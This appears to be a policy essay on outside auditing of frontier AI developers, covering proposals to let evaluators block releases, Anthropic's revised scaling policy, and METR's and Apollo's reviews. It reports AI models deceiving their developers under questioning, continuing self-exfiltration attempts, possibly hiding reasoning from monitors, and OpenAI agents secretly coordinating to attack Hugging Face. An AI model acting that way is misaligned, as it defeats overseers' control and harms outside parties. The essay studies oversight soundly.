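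One of those chief executives, Amodei, has himself asked for a binding power. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that the US government regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

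Amodei had earlier thought such rules premature. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei says the danger has since become clear from the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, and that disclosure is no longer enough.

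The company's Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) turned the idea into a legislative proposal, applies only to developers that pass two thresholds. They must train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. In one of the options for enforcement, a government agency could then act in any of four situations:

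- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of a model already on sale. The evaluator still could not order anything, but its findings would give the agency legal grounds to act, which findings under the White House Accord do not. The condition about time and access matters just as much, because a company that narrowed an audit until the evaluator could find nothing would give the agency a reason to stop its next release.

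OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a release, and that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan depends on do not exist yet. The two companies that have since admitted embedded evaluators therefore disagree about whether anyone outside should have the final decision.

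The best argument for letting auditors block a release is that some harms cannot be reversed or compensated. A fine would not help the victims of an engineered disease, and a critical report published after the release may come too late. The other main argument is about competition, and Anthropic's conduct illustrates it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised for more than two years not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards for what the model could do. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that promise.

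Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

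Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections match theirs. It also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not weaken any protection already in place.

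Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has done so first, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

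Anthropic offers more outside review in place of the pledge. It must commission a review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment in public. They can recommend ways to reduce the risk and publish anything except confidential information. Since a revision in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

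This gives the auditor public readers but no power over the decision. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The outside review starts around when the report goes to the board, after both executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this. For now, a reviewer's recommendations will usually arrive after the main decision.

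The episode weakens the case for relying on a company's own promises, because Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had occurred, though it doesn't show that the company ignored a finding. Anthropic's reasoning points towards a common rule for all developers, and the policy itself says it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. A government that can stop all the competitors removes the fear that the others will race ahead, at least among the companies it can reach. An outside reader can't stop them, so a company could truthfully write in its answer that the auditor was right and that it was going ahead because its competitors were.

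### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a power to block is that officials will use it slowly or wrongly. One example came in June 2026, when Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline after the Trump administration cited a way to get round the model's safeguards. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

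In the same month, Anthropic proposed giving government the power to block models, with protections that would matter in such a dispute. The agency could act only in the listed situations, not on its own view of the risk. In one version it would have to persuade a court, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. These protections make mistaken or politically motivated orders less likely, but they also slow down justified ones. To reduce the delay, Anthropic suggests fast-track lawsuits, or temporary orders that expire unless a court upholds them. Somebody must still decide what counts as a "significant" risk of catastrophe, and evaluators cannot yet measure that risk very precisely.

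Politics may decide whether auditors get more than referral before the debate on the merits is settled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Letting an outside auditor read and refer asks less of developers than giving the auditor a veto, and it is closer to what some developers already do.

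The main risk of showing findings to an outside reader is a leak. An attacker could use a report on an unfixed security hole to find it, and each new recipient might lose the report or pass it on. Brundage and colleagues would keep the most sensitive material on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team could read it. Anthropic's proposal would exempt incident reports from public records laws. A regulator can also learn that a serious fault exists, and when the company will fix it, without receiving instructions for exploiting it. These measures address most of the objection when the reader is a regulator, but less of it when the reader is the public, which may have to wait until the fault is fixed.

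Both proposals also need a body to license or accredit auditors, and the industry may capture it. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models, so the body would probably recruit from the companies it oversees or from their auditors. Manheim and colleagues concede that their standards board would not by itself prevent capture. The FAA, on which Amodei models his proposal, is an awkward precedent for supporters of blocking. It could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in two crashes, but it relied on Boeing for the information it needed to use that power. Schwab recounts how the agency delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who were under commercial pressure to avoid new pilot training for the aircraft.

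Rules on waiting periods, disclosure of financial ties and random assignment of evaluators, which Anthropic suggests for high-stakes cases, would help. Publishing reviews may help more, because outsiders can then see whether a licensed auditor ever finds anything. Supporters of a veto therefore have a reason to want outsiders to read them too.

The last objection is that companies will tell a more powerful auditor less. Manheim and colleagues write that people who see an audit of their work as hostile may deceive the auditor or do the minimum to fix each fault. A written record that a regulator can read may also make companies somewhat less open, even if the auditor has no veto, because lawyers will want to check every answer. Supporters reply that penalties for false statements can replace some of the lost goodwill, at least for documents and logs. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge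 that it is not yet feasible for audits to rule out deliberate deception.

### A simple cost test

A simplified calculation shows where the three positions part. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose a company acts on a finding when

*C* < *r* × *L* + *q* × *P*

Here *C* is the cost of the fix, including any delay, and *L* is what an accident would cost the company. The fix reduces the chance of an accident by *r*. If the company does nothing, others find out with probability *q*, and the company then faces a penalty *P* in fines, lost customers or a lower share price.

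Say the fix costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion loss by one percentage point. The company doesn't know about the fault until the audit, when it learns that the fix is worth $20 million (0.01 × $2 billion). Referral is supposed to work by giving the company this information, which would be enough if the fix cost $10 million, but the company declines to spend $50 million.

With an outside reader, the company's inaction might become known. If the chance of that is 20% and the penalty would be $200 million, doing nothing costs the company another $40 million on average. The fix is now worth $60 million to the company, so the company makes it.

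A power to block changes the company's calculation more drastically. If an agency can keep the model off the market until the company fixes the fault, and each week of delay costs $100 million, the company will fix it immediately. It will do so even if the finding is wrong, because arguing for a week costs twice as much as the repair.

If the company would bear the whole $2 billion loss, its original refusal was sensible. The fix cost $50 million and prevented $20 million of expected harm, so the threat of exposure made the company waste $30 million. Outside pressure is easier to justify when most of the harm falls on other people. If the same accident would also cost outsiders $18 billion, reducing its chance by one percentage point would be worth $200 million in total, four times the cost of the fix, but the company would still count only its own $20 million.

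In that case, with a penalty of $200 million and a 20% chance of exposure, the company counts only $60 million in benefits from a fix. It would therefore make a $50 million fix but not a $100 million one, even though the larger fix is still well worth making. For the company to take full account of the harm to outsiders, *q* × *P* would have to reach $180 million. That requires a penalty of $900 million at a 20% chance of exposure, but only $180 million if exposure is certain. Publishing every unanswered finding can therefore have much of the effect of a much larger fine.

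Supporters of giving auditors the power to block can argue that no penalty is large enough for the worst accidents. If an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, each percentage point of risk adds $10 billion of expected harm, but a penalty cannot take more from a company than it owns.

Competition raises the cost of the fix. Perhaps $35 million of the $50 million is business that would go to competitors during the delay. If a common rule made every developer wait, the fix would cost only $15 million, and the company would make it without any threat of exposure. Anthropic argues for industry-wide rules on the same grounds.

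Which position is right therefore depends largely on how companies and auditors behave. Cheap fixes are little help in deciding, because we would expect a company to make them under all three positions. It is more useful to look at whether a company acts on findings that would be expensive to address or would delay a launch, when nobody can force it to. The calculation also assumes that the auditor found the fault and described it fully, so it matters whether auditors see enough and are free to say what they saw. The threat of exposure has no effect if *q* is close to zero, so it also matters whether anyone outside the company ever learns that it did nothing.

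## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR's written recommendations

Companies rarely disclose what they did with an outsider's finding, but METR has published enough about a handful of its reviews to show what it recommended and sometimes how the company responded. The nonprofit began as ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026. In the reviews below, METR mostly read a company's argument that a model was safe and told the company where the argument was weak.

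### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI can't recall a model once people have copied it, so before the release it wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Its researchers planned to retrain that model to obey dangerous requests and to improve at biology and hacking, then test whether it reached "High" capability, one of the danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

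METR, SecureBio and the safety expert Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. They read a draft of the research paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR's 17 recommendations went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI decided in advance what METR could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and propose further tests or better ways of eliciting dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the rules allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. These limits ruled out any recommendation that would have delayed the launch for long, so the results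 can't show how OpenAI would have treated one.

METR later compared its recommendations with OpenAI's published paper and counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent | Less urgent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
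| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine. METR graded one urgent item as only partly addressed, and OpenAI may have counted it as done. The totals in the model card are also slightly puzzling. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, 12 of them urgent, and that it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. If 17 came from METR, the other two reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six would make 11 urgent recommendations, not 12. Perhaps OpenAI merged recommendations that overlapped. The difference is small, but the two parties' numbers differ even in this unusually well-documented case.

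OpenAI adopted a larger share of the urgent recommendations than of the rest. If it had picked eight of the 17 at random, it would have covered at least five of the six urgent ones only about 4% of the time. OpenAI seems to have followed METR's priorities, though METR may also have marked as urgent the things it thought OpenAI could finish in time. OpenAI gave METR reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, so these count as declined with reasons rather than ignored.

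Some of the adopted changes could have produced results unfavorable to OpenAI. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's result on ProtocolQA could decide whether it counted as High. METR asked for checks on the test, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because the old one had made them look better than they were. METR also asked OpenAI to train the attacker's version of gpt-oss on material more like the test, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors.

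That extra training might have raised gpt-oss's score above the experts' shortly before its release, but every model scored below 42%, the median among the 19 scientists who took the test. OpenAI accepted the recommendation before it could have known this, which counts in favour of referral.

METR was generous in places when judging whether its recommendations had been implemented. It had asked for graphs showing how scores on the biology and hacking tests rose when the model had more computing power to work out its answers. OpenAI published such graphs for one test, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented, though "narrowed" would be more accurate.

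### The missing criteria for "High"

The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly met was to provide clear criteria for calling a model High. Without them, a company can decide how bad its results are after seeing them. OpenAI replied that it makes the judgement through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. It did explain why ProtocolQA belonged among the tests, which was part of METR's request. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

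OpenAI's position has some merit. OpenAI had already said in its framework that test scores inform the judgement but do not settle it, and a fixed score on a faulty test can mislead, as the old version of ProtocolQA had shown. METR accepts that new tests make it awkward to fix thresholds long in advance. It suggests that a company could update the thresholds regularly and show them to outside reviewers before each round of testing.

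OpenAI said it already had the thresholds, so showing them to METR would have taken very little work, but it would have made it harder for OpenAI to reinterpret an inconvenient result later. OpenAI had been willing to rerun every model on a corrected test, which was surely more work, so effort alone doesn't explain which recommendations it accepted.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which came out on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, deleting a passage that compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up on the recommendation about criteria. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but the deletion removed some of the evidence about the recommendation on which METR and OpenAI differed most.

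### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic gave METR a broader task in the same months. Anthropic had written a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting a weakness in Anthropic's code for a later model to exploit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk was very low but not negligible, and describes the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later place on itself.

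METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and assessed the last version on 26 October. An early draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), raises nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, and METR had dropped at least 11 of the original 23 because Anthropic either changed its report or gave answers that satisfied METR. Anthropic also addressed a number of points that METR had raised only in conversation.

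One substantive correction concerned the effect of training on Claude models' written reasoning. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic partly relied on reading it to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out but keep misbehaving. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on the subject when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

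Anthropic was wrong about its own training, discovered the mistake because an outsider asked, and published a correction that weakened its case, although METR could not have forced it to. This is the clearest support in METR's reviews for the view that companies mainly lack knowledge.

But Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same, and METR kept a significant objection on the same topic. It thought a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without putting the goal into words. Its second objection was that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. Its third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train a later model. METR thought none of these objections was serious enough to overturn the conclusion, because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

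METR also recommended that the public version summarise the evidence Anthropic had removed, which indicated that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In response, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods, but kept the estimate private. METR considered this appropriate, although the public got less than METR had first proposed.

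The recommendations for the future are harder to trace. METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning, and found it "promising" that the company had suggested steps in that direction. It also advised testing Anthropic's monitors against known incidents or models built to misbehave. In March 2026, according to METR's list of its work, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of those monitors and found several new weaknesses. The exercise addressed the same doubt about whether the monitors worked, though it was not the test METR had proposed, and Anthropic may have wanted it even without the recommendation.

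Also in March, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places. METR published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version, and said it would issue another review if the final changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

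This arrangement lets readers compare the two reviews and see which criticisms the company was willing to address. It also means that METR assessed a revision before the public could read it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR again used two versions in its next review, published on 8 May 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and so speeding up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that couldn't replace the company's entry-level researchers was not yet close to automating the rest of science.

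Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works alone, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand, so 16 such answers can't establish that replacement is very unlikely.

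Five of the 16 nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees who might have made the opposite mistake. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

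METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also objected more broadly that showing the model could not replace a researcher did not rule out the possibility that it could dramatically speed up AI research while people still chose the direction of the research.

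METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. The public use came after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but in February the company had not shown adequate grounds for it.

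The review took nine weeks:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shares private material and the official review begins |
| 25 March | METR sends a list of its disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft of the review |
| 27 April | METR sends two versions, one on the existing report and one on the report as Anthropic is expected to revise it |
| 8 May | METR publishes both and recommends that readers use the first |

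The first version lists five significant and four minor issues, and the second drops one of each. METR expected Anthropic to state that one employee had not given a direct answer, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR was still waiting for both corrections when it published, six weeks after sending its list. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

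An editor could have made both corrections in a few minutes. Fixing the other seven issues would have required a better survey or a new argument. METR recommended an answer option for chances below 1%, more participants, neutral wording and other kinds of evidence, such as how fast Anthropic's methods were improving. Most of these recommendations concerned the next survey, and Anthropic could not have acted on them in an existing report, so it would be unfair to say it ignored them.

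Some of the other evidence appeared later. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated that research was moving at least 1.5 times as fast as before. This estimate addresses METR's concern about partial automation much more directly than a survey about replacing junior staff does. Anthropic had its own reasons to measure the speed-up, so METR's influence is hard to judge.

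### The August report and the warning threshold

By the autumn, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy, which its models reach when they speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The disagreement had practical consequences. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

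METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report in two parts. It had only the report's internal text for the first part, on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

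For the second part METR had eleven weeks, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Its best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, though this doesn't establish what was true in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a firmer conclusion than the review and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

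Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He did not say in the post whether the July models had crossed the threshold. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

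The finding therefore counts as deferred, with a rough date. A few weeks is a reasonable time to answer a difficult question, but it is a long time if the threshold is supposed to give early warning, since the models in dispute dated from July.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge Anthropic's answer when it comes. In May, METR asked Anthropic to report more sources of evidence, and the company has since shown a good deal of it to METR but much less to others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

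### What happened to each recommendation

The table below sorts the traceable recommendations by what happened to them. Neither company published what the changes cost, so the third column gives estimates based on the work involved. The last column shows whether acting on the recommendation would have limited the company's later choices, for example by fixing a standard in advance.

| Item | What happened | Likely cost | Limits later choices? |
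|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025)** | | | |
| Check ProtocolQA | Acted on; all models rerun | Medium | No |
| Train on similar biology material | Acted on | Medium | No |
| Graphs for biology and hacking tests | Narrowed to one test | Low | No |
| State the attacker's assumed resources | Acted on | Low | Slightly |
| Report the model's refusals | Acted on, by METR's count | Low | No |
| Publish criteria for "High" | Narrowed; thresholds stayed private | Low | Yes |
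| Eleven less urgent items | Three acted on, eight declined with reasons | At most 14 business days each | Varies |
| **Anthropic, sabotage report (2025)** | | | |
| Give details of training pressure on reasoning | Acted on; report revised | Medium | No |
| Avoid such pressure in future | Deferred; steps suggested for later models | Possibly high | Yes |
| Summarise redacted evidence | Narrowed, with METR's agreement | Low | No |
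| Three significant objections | Unresolved at publication | Medium | Slightly |
| **Anthropic, February report (2026)** | | | |
| Correct two statements about the survey | Deferred; still expected on 8 May | Very low | No |
| Improve the next survey | Left for later reports | Low | Yes |
| Address partial automation of research | Unresolved in May; speed-up estimated by September | Medium | Yes |
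| **Anthropic, August report (2026)** | | | |
| Warning threshold plausibly crossed | Deferred; answer promised on 5 November | High | Yes |

Both companies were fairly willing to run another test, investigate a question of fact or clarify a text. They had not fully acted on any of the five items marked "Yes" when METR published the relevant review. An improved survey is one of those five because precise answers can contradict a claim that the risk is very low, whereas answers to the old question hardly could.

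The pattern fits the idea that companies accept advice more readily when it leaves their later decisions open, but it rests on five recommendations and a debatable way of sorting them. Recommendations that limit a company's choices also tend to be difficult to carry out, and changing how a company trains models takes longer than redrawing a graph. METR usually published within weeks of sending its final comments, too early to see whether companies made the slower changes. The best evidence that discretion matters separately from difficulty is a single recommendation to OpenAI, about the gpt-oss criteria, because OpenAI said the thresholds already existed.

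### How far these reviews can be trusted as a sample

In all these reviews, the company chose to be reviewed and could usually edit or stop the publication. A developer that meant to ignore METR would have little reason to invite it in. Those that did invite METR also had a reason to behave well while it was deciding what to write. The success rates are therefore probably higher than an auditor would achieve across the whole industry. Averaging them would be a mistake, especially because the eight METR recommendations that OpenAI implemented on gpt-oss range from a new set of training data to a clearer description of an attacker.

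It is also uncertain how many of the changes METR caused. Three reviewers commented on gpt-oss, and Anthropic had its own staff review the first sabotage report in parallel, so either company might have found some of the same faults on its own. The exception is the correction about training pressure, for which METR records Anthropic's first answer, METR's follow-up question and the resulting revision.

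These reviews show that an auditor without formal power can correct a company's beliefs about its own model, and that a company may accept a test whose result could embarrass it. They show much less about what a company does when METR's advice conflicts with a launch, because neither company faced that choice. METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss, and it agreed with Anthropic in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 that the risk was low.

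## Findings about whether a model should be released or kept running

Some outsiders have advised a developer against deploying a model, or investigated models that had already caused damage. Acting on such findings can delay a company by weeks, so they are a much harder test of whether referral works than a request for another graph.

It is hard to tell how much a finding of this kind mattered, because companies also change course for their own reasons. It helps to ask whether the finding was new to the company, whether a change followed, and whether the change would have happened anyway. An auditor may deserve credit even for repeating what employees already knew, since an outside warning can help them win an argument they were losing. But then there should be some sign that the company would otherwise have left the problem alone.

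### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for deception and sabotage. Anthropic included Apollo's summary in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Apollo reported that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. When the model schemed against its developers, it sometimes kept up the deception under questioning.

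Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, and found it less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version "either internally or externally".

Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to a known fault in the early version, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used the sort of prompt an ordinary assistant would get. Anthropic still called the increase in the behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

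While investigating the model's excessive obedience, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that contained harmful system prompts. It restored them and made several other changes to the training. In one of Anthropic's own tests, system prompts asked the model to deceive users, for example by selling them sham medical products. Early versions of the model complied almost every time, while the released version complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

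Anthropic would probably have made these changes without Apollo. Its own testers had seen early versions help plan terrorist attacks in simulations, which was reason enough to fix the model before selling it. The advice was also easier to accept than it sounds, because it concerned a version still in training. Accepting the same advice about the finished model would have meant not launching it.

Apollo did not test the finished model. Anthropic relied on scenarios similar to Apollo's in its own automated audits to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like its other models. A contributor to the discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to receive such a warning and then not hire Apollo again.

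A better reason for a second audit, given in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, is that obvious faults hide subtle ones. An auditor who keeps finding excessive obedience may wrongly blame it for deception, and has less time to look for other faults. The American and British government institutes also tested the model before its release, as Quartz reports, but concentrated on catastrophic risks, hacking and autonomy.

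It is also unclear whether Anthropic followed the advice about internal use. Its assessment drew on pilot use of early versions inside and outside the company, but does not specify whether the version Apollo tested was one of them.

Anthropic was just as tolerant of a fault that its own staff found. When the model believed that an escape from Anthropic's servers was already under way, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company judged that its security would stop a real attempt and that its models rarely start one. That judgement may well have been right, but it means that a fault found late could still be present at launch, regardless of who found it.

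### METR's private reports to four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was not tied to any release. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, showed all four companies a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

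The public version reveals little about how any one company behaved. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. Readers cannot check whether a company has fixed a weakness if they don't know which company had it.

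METR's summary doesn't describe any changes that companies made in response. The private reports may have led to some changes, and the companies could say so without revealing much. None of the three questions currently has a public answer for any of the four companies.

This matters most for OpenAI, which had told METR how it monitored its agents. About two months after METR published its report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that the company ran without its usual monitors of agents' reasoning. An outsider would need to read METR's private report to know whether OpenAI neglected a serious finding about that gap or the exercise missed a weakness in one of the areas it covered.

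METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026. A second round could show whether weaknesses from the first persist, if METR is allowed to say where it found them.

### The investigations of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July. It then had to decide, with a lot of money at stake, whether to keep training and testing such models. On 28 July METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day OpenAI agreed terms with two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

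*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for two days each time.

The investigators returned twice, each time after gaps in the evidence emerged. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After their first report they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and their second report said the data were incomplete. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They also learned on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had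 taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent that had organised much of the work.

The referral clearly got a result here, because OpenAI supplied more evidence within weeks of being told that what it had provided was inadequate. It would have had little reason to prepare the additional evidence for outsiders if nobody had asked. To help, OpenAI spent staff time in a busy period and provided free use of its models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000, but helping did not restrict what it could do with its models afterwards.

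Other limits remained to the end:

- The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not look through those systems themselves.
- They could not examine events before 26 June or after 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier message boards and their later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems.
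- They could not assess how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a broader pattern.
- They could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

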